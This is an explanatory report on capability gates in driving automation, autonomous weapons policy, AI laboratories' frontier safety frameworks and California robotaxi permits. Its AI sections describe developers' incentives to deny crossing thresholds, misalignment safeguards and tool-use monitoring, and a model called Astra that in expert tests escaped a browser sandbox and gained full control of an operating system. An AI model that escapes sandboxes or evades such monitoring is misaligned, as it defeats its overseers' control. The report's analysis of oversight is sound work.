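# Staged autonomy in cars, weapons and AI models: whether capability gates hold in practice

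## What a capability gate is and how to tell whether it held

Staged autonomy is the practice of handing control from people to machines one step at a time. Car makers, armed forces and artificial intelligence (AI) companies all work this way, or say they do. Each has a ladder of steps, and a higher step means either that the machine does more without a person or that it has become capable of something more dangerous. A capability gate is a rule that forbids the builder to move up a step, or to carry on past one, until the builder has met a stated condition. The gatekeeper is the person or body with the power to refuse the move.

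Builders have many reasons to move to a higher stage of autonomy that have nothing to do with safety. Robotaxi companies have launch dates, weapons programmes have budgets and adversaries, and AI laboratories have rivals. It is therefore fair to ask whether a builder made a particular move because of evidence of safety, or made it to meet a schedule and completed the paperwork afterwards.

### From ten levels to three frameworks

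The best-known early statement of graded autonomy is in an underwater engineering report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how operators could control remote undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms, and how much of that work a computer could take over. Its scale has ten levels, which Shneiderman (2020) reprints in their later, widely cited wording in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it allows the human a limited time to object and then acts. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. The step from level 5 to level 6 matters because the computer no longer needs a response from the human before it acts.

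Designers had traditionally given each task either to the person or to the machine, according to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). The intermediate levels of the scale were new, and were meant to keep operators involved enough to know what was going on. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) then divided a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and offered their model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far.

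These levels were aids to design, and a system didn't have to meet any condition to move from one to the next. Sheridan remarked in 2000, as quoted by Shneiderman, that the level descriptions had "been taken more seriously than were expected". The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, was harsher in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), where it called the levels attractive but "unproductive" as the scientific grounding for a development roadmap. Shneiderman objects that a single line from human control to computer control makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control, when a good design can offer plenty of both. His examples also show that a machine's place on such a line is a poor guide to its danger. A pacemaker acts with no human in control and is safe enough to implant, while a land mine, which he classes with clocks and mousetraps as a simple device,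 is deadly. A system's level alone therefore indicates little about its safety, and any protection a gate gives has to come from the condition for moving to the next level.

Three frameworks now apply capability gates where mistakes can kill. For cars, the engineering standards body SAE International issued J3016 in 2014 and revised it in 2021. The document sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary of the first edition, draws a key distinction between Level 2, where the human still performs part of the driving task, and Level 3, where the system performs all of it while engaged. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading AI agents, cites J3016 as proof that regulation can be based on such a scale, and permits for driverless cars have developed around it.

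In the United States, Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, governs autonomous weapons. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines these as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some must pass a senior review, in which three top defence officials must approve them before formal development and three must approve them again before fielding. The directive exempts whole classes of weapon from this review and allows a waiver for a single weapon "in cases of urgent military need". It does not ban autonomous weapons or, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes, require a "human in the loop".

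AI laboratories were the last to adopt the idea, in late 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a policy built on capability thresholds, which are abilities that, if a model has them, require its developer to add safeguards or stop. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if they are not. In its worked example, X is the ability to coach a non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon. Y requires that determined users reliably fail to get that coaching from the model, and that terrorists be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights could run the model without the developer's controls. Sixteen developers promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024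 to publish such policies, and twelve published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

### A taxonomy, a review and a promise

It is tempting to treat these as three versions of one thing. They do different jobs, and only some of them can stop anybody.

J3016 is a taxonomy that names levels of driving automation. SAE International's 2014 summary calls the levels "descriptive rather than normative" and adds that they "imply no particular order of market introduction". SAE International's *J3016* (2016) disclaims any intention to impose requirements on driving systems. A car's level reflects what its designers expect of it, whatever happens on the road. In an example from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a driver who stops watching the road while cruise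 control is on still has the role of driver. By the same reasoning, a Level 4 car that drives badly is still a Level 4 car. People tend to use the levels for more than classification. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found that people draw on the taxonomy when they buy cars and policymakers use it in their communication, but that it often fails to address what these groups need to know. A level becomes a gate only when a regulator makes a permit depend on it, and the regulator's condition then has to be judged on its own merits.

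Under Directive 3000.09, officials review each weapon against a list of requirements. Before development they must verify, among other things, that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the weapon will break off the engagement or ask for instructions if it cannot keep to the intended time and area. The review can stop a weapon, because the directive's flow chart gives this instruction for systems that are not approved: "Do not develop or field the system." However, the directive sets no numerical pass mark. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it leaves the reviewers to decide what is acceptable.

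The laboratories' thresholds are conditional promises about what a developer will do if a future model turns out to be dangerous. A taxonomy makes no such commitment, and a review is, at least in principle, more flexible. But the developer also runs the tests and interprets the results. The Carnegie Endowment's primer, which is sympathetic to the approach, warns against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies racing towards large commercial opportunities. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of compliance. Companies also have a mixed record on earlier AI promises. One study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that they did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, the protection that thresholds most often call for. Law has begun to help outsiders check. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy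 for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to share their risk mitigation practices.

A promise can also become little more than a review. Google DeepMind's first framework named its thresholds but left the company to choose the safeguards case by case, so the company was in effect promising to review itself.

### Permission or hazard

The three frameworks also differ in which result the builder wants. In driving and weapons, a higher step is a permission the builder seeks. The Defense Science Board wanted more autonomy, whatever it thought of the ten levels. It told the Pentagon to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*. Such a builder collects evidence and argues its case. It will be tempted to overstate how safe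 the system is or, where a lower category is exempt from the gate, to describe the system as belonging to that category.

In an AI laboratory, reaching a higher step means the developer has found a hazard in its own product. Crossing the threshold earns the developer nothing and may bring a great deal of security work, misuse filtering and delay, so the developer is tempted to deny having crossed it. Anthropic came close to conceding this when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, one justification for the rewrite was that the old thresholds triggered such burdensome measures, possibly even a pause, that the company had an incentive not to declare them reached.

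Missing evidence therefore blocks some systems and not others. A weapon that requires senior review is not developed without approval, whereas an AI model that nobody has shown to be dangerous goes on sale unless its developer has promised otherwise. As a result, weak tests leave a robotaxi company without the proof it needs but give an AI company a reassuring result.

A laboratory that wants to stay below a threshold needs to show that its model has not reached it. According to the Carnegie Endowment's primer, testers usually set tasks easier than the dangerous activity itself, such as written questions about biology. If the model does badly, they infer that it could not guide someone through building a weapon. They learn much less from a good score, because answering questions is far easier than producing a weapon. Even a poor score may be due to clumsy prompting or missing tools, and the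 primer concludes that fully ruling out a dangerous capability will probably never be possible.

Some developers have treated missing evidence as a reason for caution, much as a permit office would. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced that a new model had triggered an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. This is the most encouraging part of these policies' early record, but it does not show whether the safeguards were good enough.

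### Six questions to ask of any move

Six questions, each narrower than whether the builder "followed the framework", apply to all three fields. The broader question is not useful on its own because the incentives differ so much. For a laboratory, the "move" is a decision to release a model or keep developing it once a threshold is near.

1. Did someone fix the condition beforehand?
2. Did the evidence exist before the decision?
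3. Could the gatekeeper refuse?
4. Has the gatekeeper ever refused or delayed a move?
5. Did the condition stay the same as the system neared it?
6. Did the gatekeeper withdraw permission when bad evidence came?

A condition should be set before the system exists, so that nobody can tailor it to the system. It should also be precise, because a loose condition gives a decision-maker in a hurry more room to find that the system meets it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI partial credit for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but criticized the company for not explicitly tying its capability thresholds to that definition. Bengio and colleagues add that AI frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically have no explicit numerical limits on risk.

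Dates are usually enough to establish whether the evidence came before the decision. If a company announces a launch before it has the test results, the results cannot have been the reason for the decision. Directive 3000.09 sensibly requires reviewers to see plans for testing before development and the tests themselves before fielding. The evidence must also concern the system in question. An AI model can gain abilities after its evaluation through further training or new tools, so an earlier finding that it lacked a capability may no longer be true.

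If a gatekeeper cannot refuse approval, a system advances on schedule whether or not it is ready. The Pentagon's review looks strong in this respect because all three officials must approve, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the requirement. An AI laboratory is its own gatekeeper. Some of the early policies involved the company's board and mentioned outside audits, which adds scrutiny but leaves the decision inside the firm.

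Whether a gatekeeper has ever used the power is the hardest of the six to interpret. In 2019, seven years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or officials had waived the review for any that did. The statement alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver one of the directive's "significant loopholes".

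The same ambiguity affects any gate that has never stopped anyone. Builders may know the condition, prepare for it and reach the gate only when they can pass, which is how the laboratories' promises are supposed to work. The Carnegie Endowment's primer describes these promises as roadmaps, and quotes Anthropic on how its security and other safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" so that safeguards would be ready when the models were. A company that prepares in time will never have to pause, and its gate will have worked. But a rule that everyone ignores also produces no pauses. We can distinguish the two cases by looking at what builders did before they reached the gate. Evidence of preparation includes a redesigned system, a withdrawn application, money spent on safeguards before customers asked for them, or a delayed launch. If nobody can point to any such evidence, it is more likely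 that the rule was ignored.

Conditions that change as a system approaches them deserve suspicion, though sometimes the change is an honest correction. The Carnegie Endowment's primer predicted that many early tests and safeguards would look ill-conceived within a year or two, and a company that could never revise them would be stuck with its first guesses. Among other changes, Anthropic's March 2025 policy revision split its thresholds for automated AI research into two levels. To judge a change, it helps to know whether it loosens the rule, how close the system was at the time, and whether the company announced it openly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi preferred the company's open retreat from hard commitments in 2026 to "silently changing the RSP [Responsible Scaling Policy] right before a release".

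A competitor clause lets a developer lower its safeguards, or not raise them, because rivals lack equivalent ones. The Carnegie Endowment's primer suggested such "escape clauses" for early voluntary commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary published alongside Anthropic's revision, stresses that the company's policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. A developer that invokes such a clause still complies with its policy, even though competition has removed the protection.

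Withdrawal matters because every approval rests on a prediction, and ordinary use is the first full test of that prediction. Stopping is also most disruptive at that stage, because passengers, military units or paying customers already depend on the system. Directive 3000.09 calls for monitoring after fielding and for a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved. AI developers can restrict or retire a model that runs on their own computers. But if they have published its weights, anyone can remove the safeguards and no one can recall the copies, so the decision to publish is the last chance to apply a gate.

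## How each framework defines its steps

Answering any of the six questions requires someone to have decided which step a system is on. The builder usually decides this, at least at first, but the basis differs by field. A carmaker goes by what it designed the system to do, a military service by how it intends to use the weapon, and an AI laboratory by what its tests suggest the model can do. A wrong label therefore means something different in each field, and how easily outsiders can detect it also varies.

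### The six levels of driving automation

J3016 begins with the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, accelerating and braking, and watching the road and responding to it, but not choosing a destination or route. A feature's level depends first on how much of this task the system performs. It also depends on the fallback, meaning who responds when the system fails or reaches the edge of the conditions it can handle. The response may be to continue driving manually or to bring the car to what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, such as a stop on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. Finally, the level depends on the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the feature is designed for, including roads, speeds and weather.

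The April 2021 text, which Kim and colleagues still treated as current in January 2026, divides the work as follows.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
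| 3, conditional | System | System | Person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is a Level 1 feature, and so is continuous lane centring. Using both together is Level 2. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it acts only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role.

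At Level 3 the person may stop watching the road but must stay able to take over when the system asks. They must also notice obvious faults that the software may not be monitoring, such as a broken suspension part. At Level 4 the system must reach a safe stop by itself if nobody responds. SAE International gives the example of a motorway feature that alerts the person in the driver's seat shortly before the motorway ends. If that person is asleep, the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition. A Level 3 car may also have a last-resort routine that stops it in its lane, but its designers rely on a person to respond first.

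Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive, though a flood or a white-out may still stop the car, as it would stop a human driver. SAE International also accepts that a car restricted to the United States for legal or commercial reasons can still be Level 5, because the restriction isn't technical.

A level means little without the operational design domain. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build despite its lower number. For this reason, SAE International calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal" and rejects fractions such as 2.5. It also assigns levels to features, not cars. One car may offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 assistance on highways, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking, so "a Level 3 car" is imprecise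 unless it refers to the feature in use.

### A label that follows intention

SAE International says that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". The manufacturer assigns a feature's level based on its knowledge of the design, development and testing, because SAE does not believe that anyone could write a complete set of tests to establish the level.

A prototype that its makers intend to be Level 4 counts as Level 4 even if it drives badly or a test driver supervises every mile.

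The manufacturer's label must match the division of work in the design. A feature that sometimes relies on a remote human to perform the fallback is Level 3, even if the manufacturer advertises it as something else. Even then, SAE International warns against calling the feature "non-compliant" or "unsafe", because J3016 sets no requirements that it could breach.

This is reasonable for a vocabulary, because engineers need a name for a system long before they finish it, and a name that changed with every malfunction would be useless. It becomes a problem when a law attaches duties to the name, because the company that chooses the label then helps choose its own duties. SAE International had reason to expect such laws, since it describes the levels as "technical rather than legal" but lists settling questions of scope in laws and regulations among the document's purposes.

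### What the critics object to

Kim and colleagues collected a decade of complaints about J3016. Their own evidence is thin, consisting of a three-hour workshop with seven experts, some of whom stood in for ordinary drivers, and a reading of manuals and media coverage. The earlier research they bring together is stronger evidence.

SAE International wrote J3016 for specialists, but the wider public now relies on it and often misunderstands it. Kim and colleagues report that Seppelt and colleagues (2019) found consumers clearly understood only Levels 0 and 5, the two ends of the scale, while everything on sale falls in between. Harms and colleagues (2021) found that 92% of European consumers thought they could already buy a self-driving car from many brands, when no Level 3 car had yet reached the European market. J3016 is not the only cause of this misunderstanding, since brand names and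 news stories also mislead people. The same research found that drivers felt less responsible for driving safely when a system's name contained "auto" instead of "assist". SAE International discourages the term "self-driving" because people use it for anything from partial assistance to a car driving with no one in it.

Specialists can also misuse these terms. Kim and colleagues give lane keeping assistance as an example of Level 1. SAE International excludes lane keeping assistance from the levels because it intervenes only momentarily, and counts continuous lane centring instead. Kim and colleagues clearly mean the continuous kind, but a buyer comparing two brochures would be unlikely to notice the difference.

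Critics worry most about the boundary between Levels 2 and 3, where the duty to watch the road passes from the driver to the system. Regulators have begun to allow for Level 2 systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, and some of these may initiate lane changes themselves. Such a system may feel just like Level 3 to the driver, who is still responsible for watching the road.

A different complaint concerns the scale's structure. Stayton and Stilgoe (2020) argued that it implies a linear progression in which machines replace people and more automation is always better. Steckhan and colleagues (2022) objected to an "all or nothing" view of human control, which leaves no room for designs in which driver and software steer together. Shneiderman made much the same objection to the ten-level scale.

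SAE International's levels are a vocabulary. They don't recommend a route, and the text doesn't treat Level 4 as "better" than Level 2, though readers can easily get that impression from the numbering from 0 to 5. SAE International built the levels on an earlier German scheme, and lists among its changes distinctions that provide for "a step-wise progression through the levels". The phrase probably means that each definition builds on the one before it, but a reader could easily take it for a development plan.

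The critics have not found a clearly better scheme. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing body, and Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, whose scheme SAE International adapted, both prefer three modes for the public: assisted, automated and autonomous. These are easier to remember, but "automated" and "autonomous" are easy to mix up. Seppelt and colleagues looked for better names for Levels 2, 3 and 4 and found no best choice. Others have tried to adapt Sheridan's ten-level scale to cars, but according to Kim and colleagues it caused new confusion.

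### One program under two labels

Suppose a company has written software that can steer, brake and respond to traffic on the mapped streets of one city in dry weather. The software can tell when the car is about to leave those streets and can pull over by itself if a sensor fails. The company could sell it in two ways.

If the manufacturer sells the system as Level 2, the person behind the wheel is the driver for the whole trip. The driver decides when it is appropriate to switch the system on, watches the road, and takes over at once when necessary, even without a warning. The system must disengage as soon as the driver asks. It may be able to pull over by itself, but nobody may rely on that. If a cyclist swerves into the lane and the car does not react, the driver is responsible for reacting.

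In a car labelled Level 4, the driver becomes a passenger, and may be asleep or not in the car at all. The system has to react to hazards such as a cyclist, and bring the car to a safe stop when something breaks. It must not start outside its mapped streets. It may delay handing back the wheel, for instance halfway round a tight bend. Before the trip, a driver or dispatcher still checks that the car is ready to operate and decides whether to engage the system.

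The code is identical under both labels. The lower label requires more of the human and less of the machine, but it isn't obviously safer, because a driver who has seen the software handle a thousand cyclists may stop watching for them.

J3016 makes it somewhat harder for a company to pick the lower label for convenience. If the company intends a driverless product and has people in the seats only while it tests, SAE International would call a Level 2 label incorrect. But the label depends on the company's own intention, and the company can describe the supervised car as a finished product that needs a driver. Where a regulator requires permits only for Level 3 and above, that description also determines whether the company needs one, which is why Tesla's use of the Level 2 label has been so contentious.

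### Weapons and the choice of target

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons by who selects the target. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon may still find, track and identify possible targets, draw the operator's attention to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the munition to its target.

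The distinction then depends on what counts as a specific target group. A particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft counts, but a model of tank does not. A weapon is semi-autonomous if the operator picks out "those tanks by the bridge", and autonomous if the operator can specify only "tanks of this type" and the weapon finds its own targets.

The directive also names a class of operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which let a person step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. This is close to level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the human has a limited time to object. The general definition of an autonomous weapon does not require that a person be able to intervene, although the department's AI principles separately call for the ability to disengage deployed AI systems that behave in unintended ways.

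A weapon's category depends on the human role in its use, not on how sophisticated it is. A crude device that fires at anything with the right radar signature is autonomous, while a missile with advanced image recognition can be semi-autonomous if a person has chosen its target.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The directive also sets out how officials may approve weapons that attack without further operator input, so the requirement cannot mean that a human must approve each attack.

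The directive allows a commander to exercise this judgement earlier, when deciding whether to send the weapon, against what kind of target, in what area and for how long. The limits on time and area help make that decision effective, as do the requirements for operators. Operators must have training and controls that trained people can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that its operators could not understand would fail the standard even if one of them pressed a button before every shot.

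The directive does not define how much human judgement is "appropriate". Its glossary explains "failure", "fielding" and "operating state", but not this term. One argument for the omission is that no single rule would suit every weapon. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has no time to approve each interception, but a rule loose enough for that crew would be far too loose for an armed drone over a town. Without a definition, however, the standard has no minimum. Its wording would allow officials to decide that a single human decision, made hours before the weapon finds a target, is appropriate.

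### One missile in two categories

A munition can change category as easily as the car software can. One example is a missile that flies to a chosen area, switches on its seeker and homes in on the first vehicle that matches a stored signature.

Under the Department of Defense's definitions, a missile with the same seeker and code can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how much the operator knows about what will be in front of the seeker. If an operator has spotted a column of tanks on a road, and times and aims the shot so that the column is very probably the only thing in view when the seeker turns on, the missile is semi-autonomous. The Department expressly includes "fire and forget" munitions in this category, as long as the tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will see only the selected targets. If another operator fires the same missile into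 a valley where such tanks may or may not turn up, it is autonomous, because the missile selects the target and nobody has chosen a particular target or group beforehand.

The semi-autonomous label exempts a weapon from the senior review, but the directive is stricter about labels than J3016 in one respect. A car can have features at several levels, each with its own label, whereas a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes counts as autonomous, so a builder can't avoid the review by adding a semi-autonomous mode. The label still depends largely on the modes in which the department *intends* the weapon to work. The directive calls for officials to document that intention before formal development and again before fielding, and it forbids commanders to use or modify the weapon outside the exempt categories without specific approval. Under J3016, a carmaker that calls its product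 driver support makes no comparable commitment about how its customers will behave.

### Thresholds that describe an ability

AI laboratories define their steps by what a model could help someone do, or could do alone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical model creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and suitable security during development. For a Critical model, it requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. Under the framework, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

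The biological thresholds show how much a definition has to specify. A model is High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what that person could have done anyway, and OpenAI fixes the comparison at the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because, if testers compared each new model with the tools available a month earlier, each might add only a little, and a series of models could pass the danger point without any one of them crossing the threshold.

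A model reaches Critical in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's most serious class. It also reaches Critical if it can complete the whole process of engineering or synthesising a biological threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment.

Anthropic's lower threshold is much the same. Under the policy it rewrote in February 2026, a model reaches that threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns helping expert teams that have moderate resources with weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

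Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons when, in a set of reference scenarios, it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. This level is closer to OpenAI's "High" threshold than to its "Critical" one, despite the name.

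OpenAI and Anthropic define their steps by describing a person and the help that person receives, which testers can imitate by giving novices a task. Google DeepMind's definition includes the resulting harm. Harm is the ultimate concern, but testers cannot observe it, so Google DeepMind's staff must estimate it. All of these definitions depend on an adjective ("meaningful", "significant", "severe") that the company interprets for itself.

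The laboratories have not agreed on whether to set a formal threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic's policy in 2025 had none. At OpenAI, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", which it could do by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It is Critical if, without human intervention, it finds previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and builds working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it devises and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

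Self-improvement is the only area where OpenAI gives a figure. A model is Critical if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that such progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and the acceleration would have been under way for months before anyone could confirm it. OpenAI gives no figure for the earlier sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent". A model is High in this area if, compared with OpenAI researchers' position in 2024, it helps as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

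The duties also differ by area. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, expresses moderate concern about the thresholds, and most about the one for cybersecurity, because only that area triggers safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). The table of High thresholds confirms that a model rated High in self-improvement but not in cybersecurity requires only tighter security controls, even though misalignment is an obvious worry in a model that does much of a laboratory's research. OpenAI does list a misalignment report for any model rated High in any area, but only as a "potential response" to an ability it is still studying.

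These definitions may change. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. Two weeks later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) still applied the 2025 conditions for Critical.

### Choosing a category for a model

Unlike a carmaker, which knows what it intends its car to do, an AI laboratory can be unsure what its model is able to do. OpenAI has dealt with this by adding, in practice, a category for models that it *treats as* High. *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, December 2025) reported that the company was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI released the first model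 it treated this way in February 2026.

OpenAI's assessment of its Astra model shows how open the wording is to interpretation. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did, citing benchmark results and expert-led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra chained attacks to escape the sandbox and run commands on the host computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control.

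That is alarming, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. A company determined to stay at High could have argued that the condition was unmet and called for more tests. OpenAI took the stricter reading, which added requirements. A High label would have required safeguards against misuse before release and, for large-scale use inside the company, safeguards against misalignment. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the Critical label required safeguards even for internal deployment. The company encrypted Astra's saved versions, monitored all its tool use, and made the model pass alignment tests before staff could use it.

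A model keeps its category when filters or access restrictions are added, just as a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 with a test driver on board. OpenAI measured Astra's skill at building exploits under the access planned for defensive security work, which is wider than the default, but the Critical label applies to the model behind both versions. With weapons, however, the same missile can move from autonomous to semi-autonomous if an operator selects the target.

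A laboratory's rating of a model can also turn out to be false. If a laboratory rates a model below Critical, and someone then gives the model a broad goal and watches it break into hardened targets using a method it devised itself, the rating was wrong. A carmaker's label cannot be disproved this way, because no crash would show that software sold as Level 2 was really Level 4. The laboratory would rather discover a wrong rating in testing, so it has a reason to act before it is certain. In August, after deciding that Astra *might* be Critical, OpenAI extended its monitoring from training and evaluation to every use of the model with tools.

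## Permits for driverless cars: how they are granted, avoided and withdrawn

California's autonomous vehicle rules apply to features at SAE Levels 3, 4 and 5, so a company selling a Level 2 system needs no permit under them. A company with a higher-level system deals with two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the car may drive itself on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also licenses limousine and charter firms, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

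Uber, Cruise and Tesla have dealt with this system differently. Uber at first refused to apply for a permit and took its cars to Arizona. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), won every permission it needed, then lost its driverless permits eleven weeks after receiving the last permission. Tesla has held the entry-level permit for years and has hardly used it.

### Four permissions from two agencies

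A company starts with a permit to test with a person in the driver's seat. Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, it must name each test driver and certify that the driver has an acceptable driving record, including no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. It must train its drivers in the limits of the software and in how to recover from hazardous situations. It must also prove that it could pay damages, and an earlier version of the rules set the amount at $5 million. Members of the public may ride if nobody pays. In March 2025, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) listed 30 companies with this permit, including Nvidia, Mercedes-Benz and Tesla.

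A company needs a second permit to take the driver out. Before applying, it must drive 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a test driver, on public roads throughout the operational design domain. Fifty cars covering 100 miles a day would finish in ten days, so the requirement is light for a fleet of that size. The company then files an assessment of the data from those miles and a description of its safety case. In the description, it must explain how it will use the cars, how it tested them, how it investigates incidents, and what remote staff can see and do. It must also give the average and maximum delay on the link between remote staff and the car.

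The DMV's third permit, for deployment, allows the company to open the service to the public. For a car that needs no driver, the company must first complete another 50,000 miles with the driver's seat empty. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside their operational design domain, and that they record sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The company must also pay a $3,275 fee and tell local authorities which roads it will use and when, but it doesn't need their consent.

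The company also certifies that its own tests have satisfied it that the cars are safe, a declaration that dates from the 2018 rules (CalChamber Alert, *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*). The DMV must then be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the rules do not define the phrase. The DMV's judgement is therefore hard for an applicant to predict, even though the numerical requirement is easy to meet.

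A company needs approval from both the DMV and the CPUC to carry paying passengers. According to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the company must hold a charter permit, a DMV deployment permit and insurance, and must write a Passenger Safety Plan. The plan explains how riders will recognise their car, how they can reach a person during the trip, and what the company will do if someone hostile approaches. The commissioners vote on the first application. Staff review later changes, checking only whether they fall within what the commissioners have already authorised.

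Some companies are still partway through the permit process. InsideEVs reported that Nuro, which is developing a robotaxi with Uber, received its driverless testing permit in April 2026 but could not yet offer paid rides. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has completed the process and has returned to the CPUC each time it expanded.

| Waymo's service area | DMV approval | Filing with CPUC | CPUC approval |
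|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Before the filing | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
| Part of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, plus a new vehicle | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 |

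The latest expansion took more than six months at the CPUC, partly because staff asked Waymo in May how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and protected riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had already objected that stalled Waymo cars could block its buses and trolleys, as it said had happened in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. Although their own question to Waymo covered much the same risk, staff rejected the protest, saying that the DMV was responsible for road safety and that the transit agency's demand for local control belonged in the CPUC's general rulemaking.

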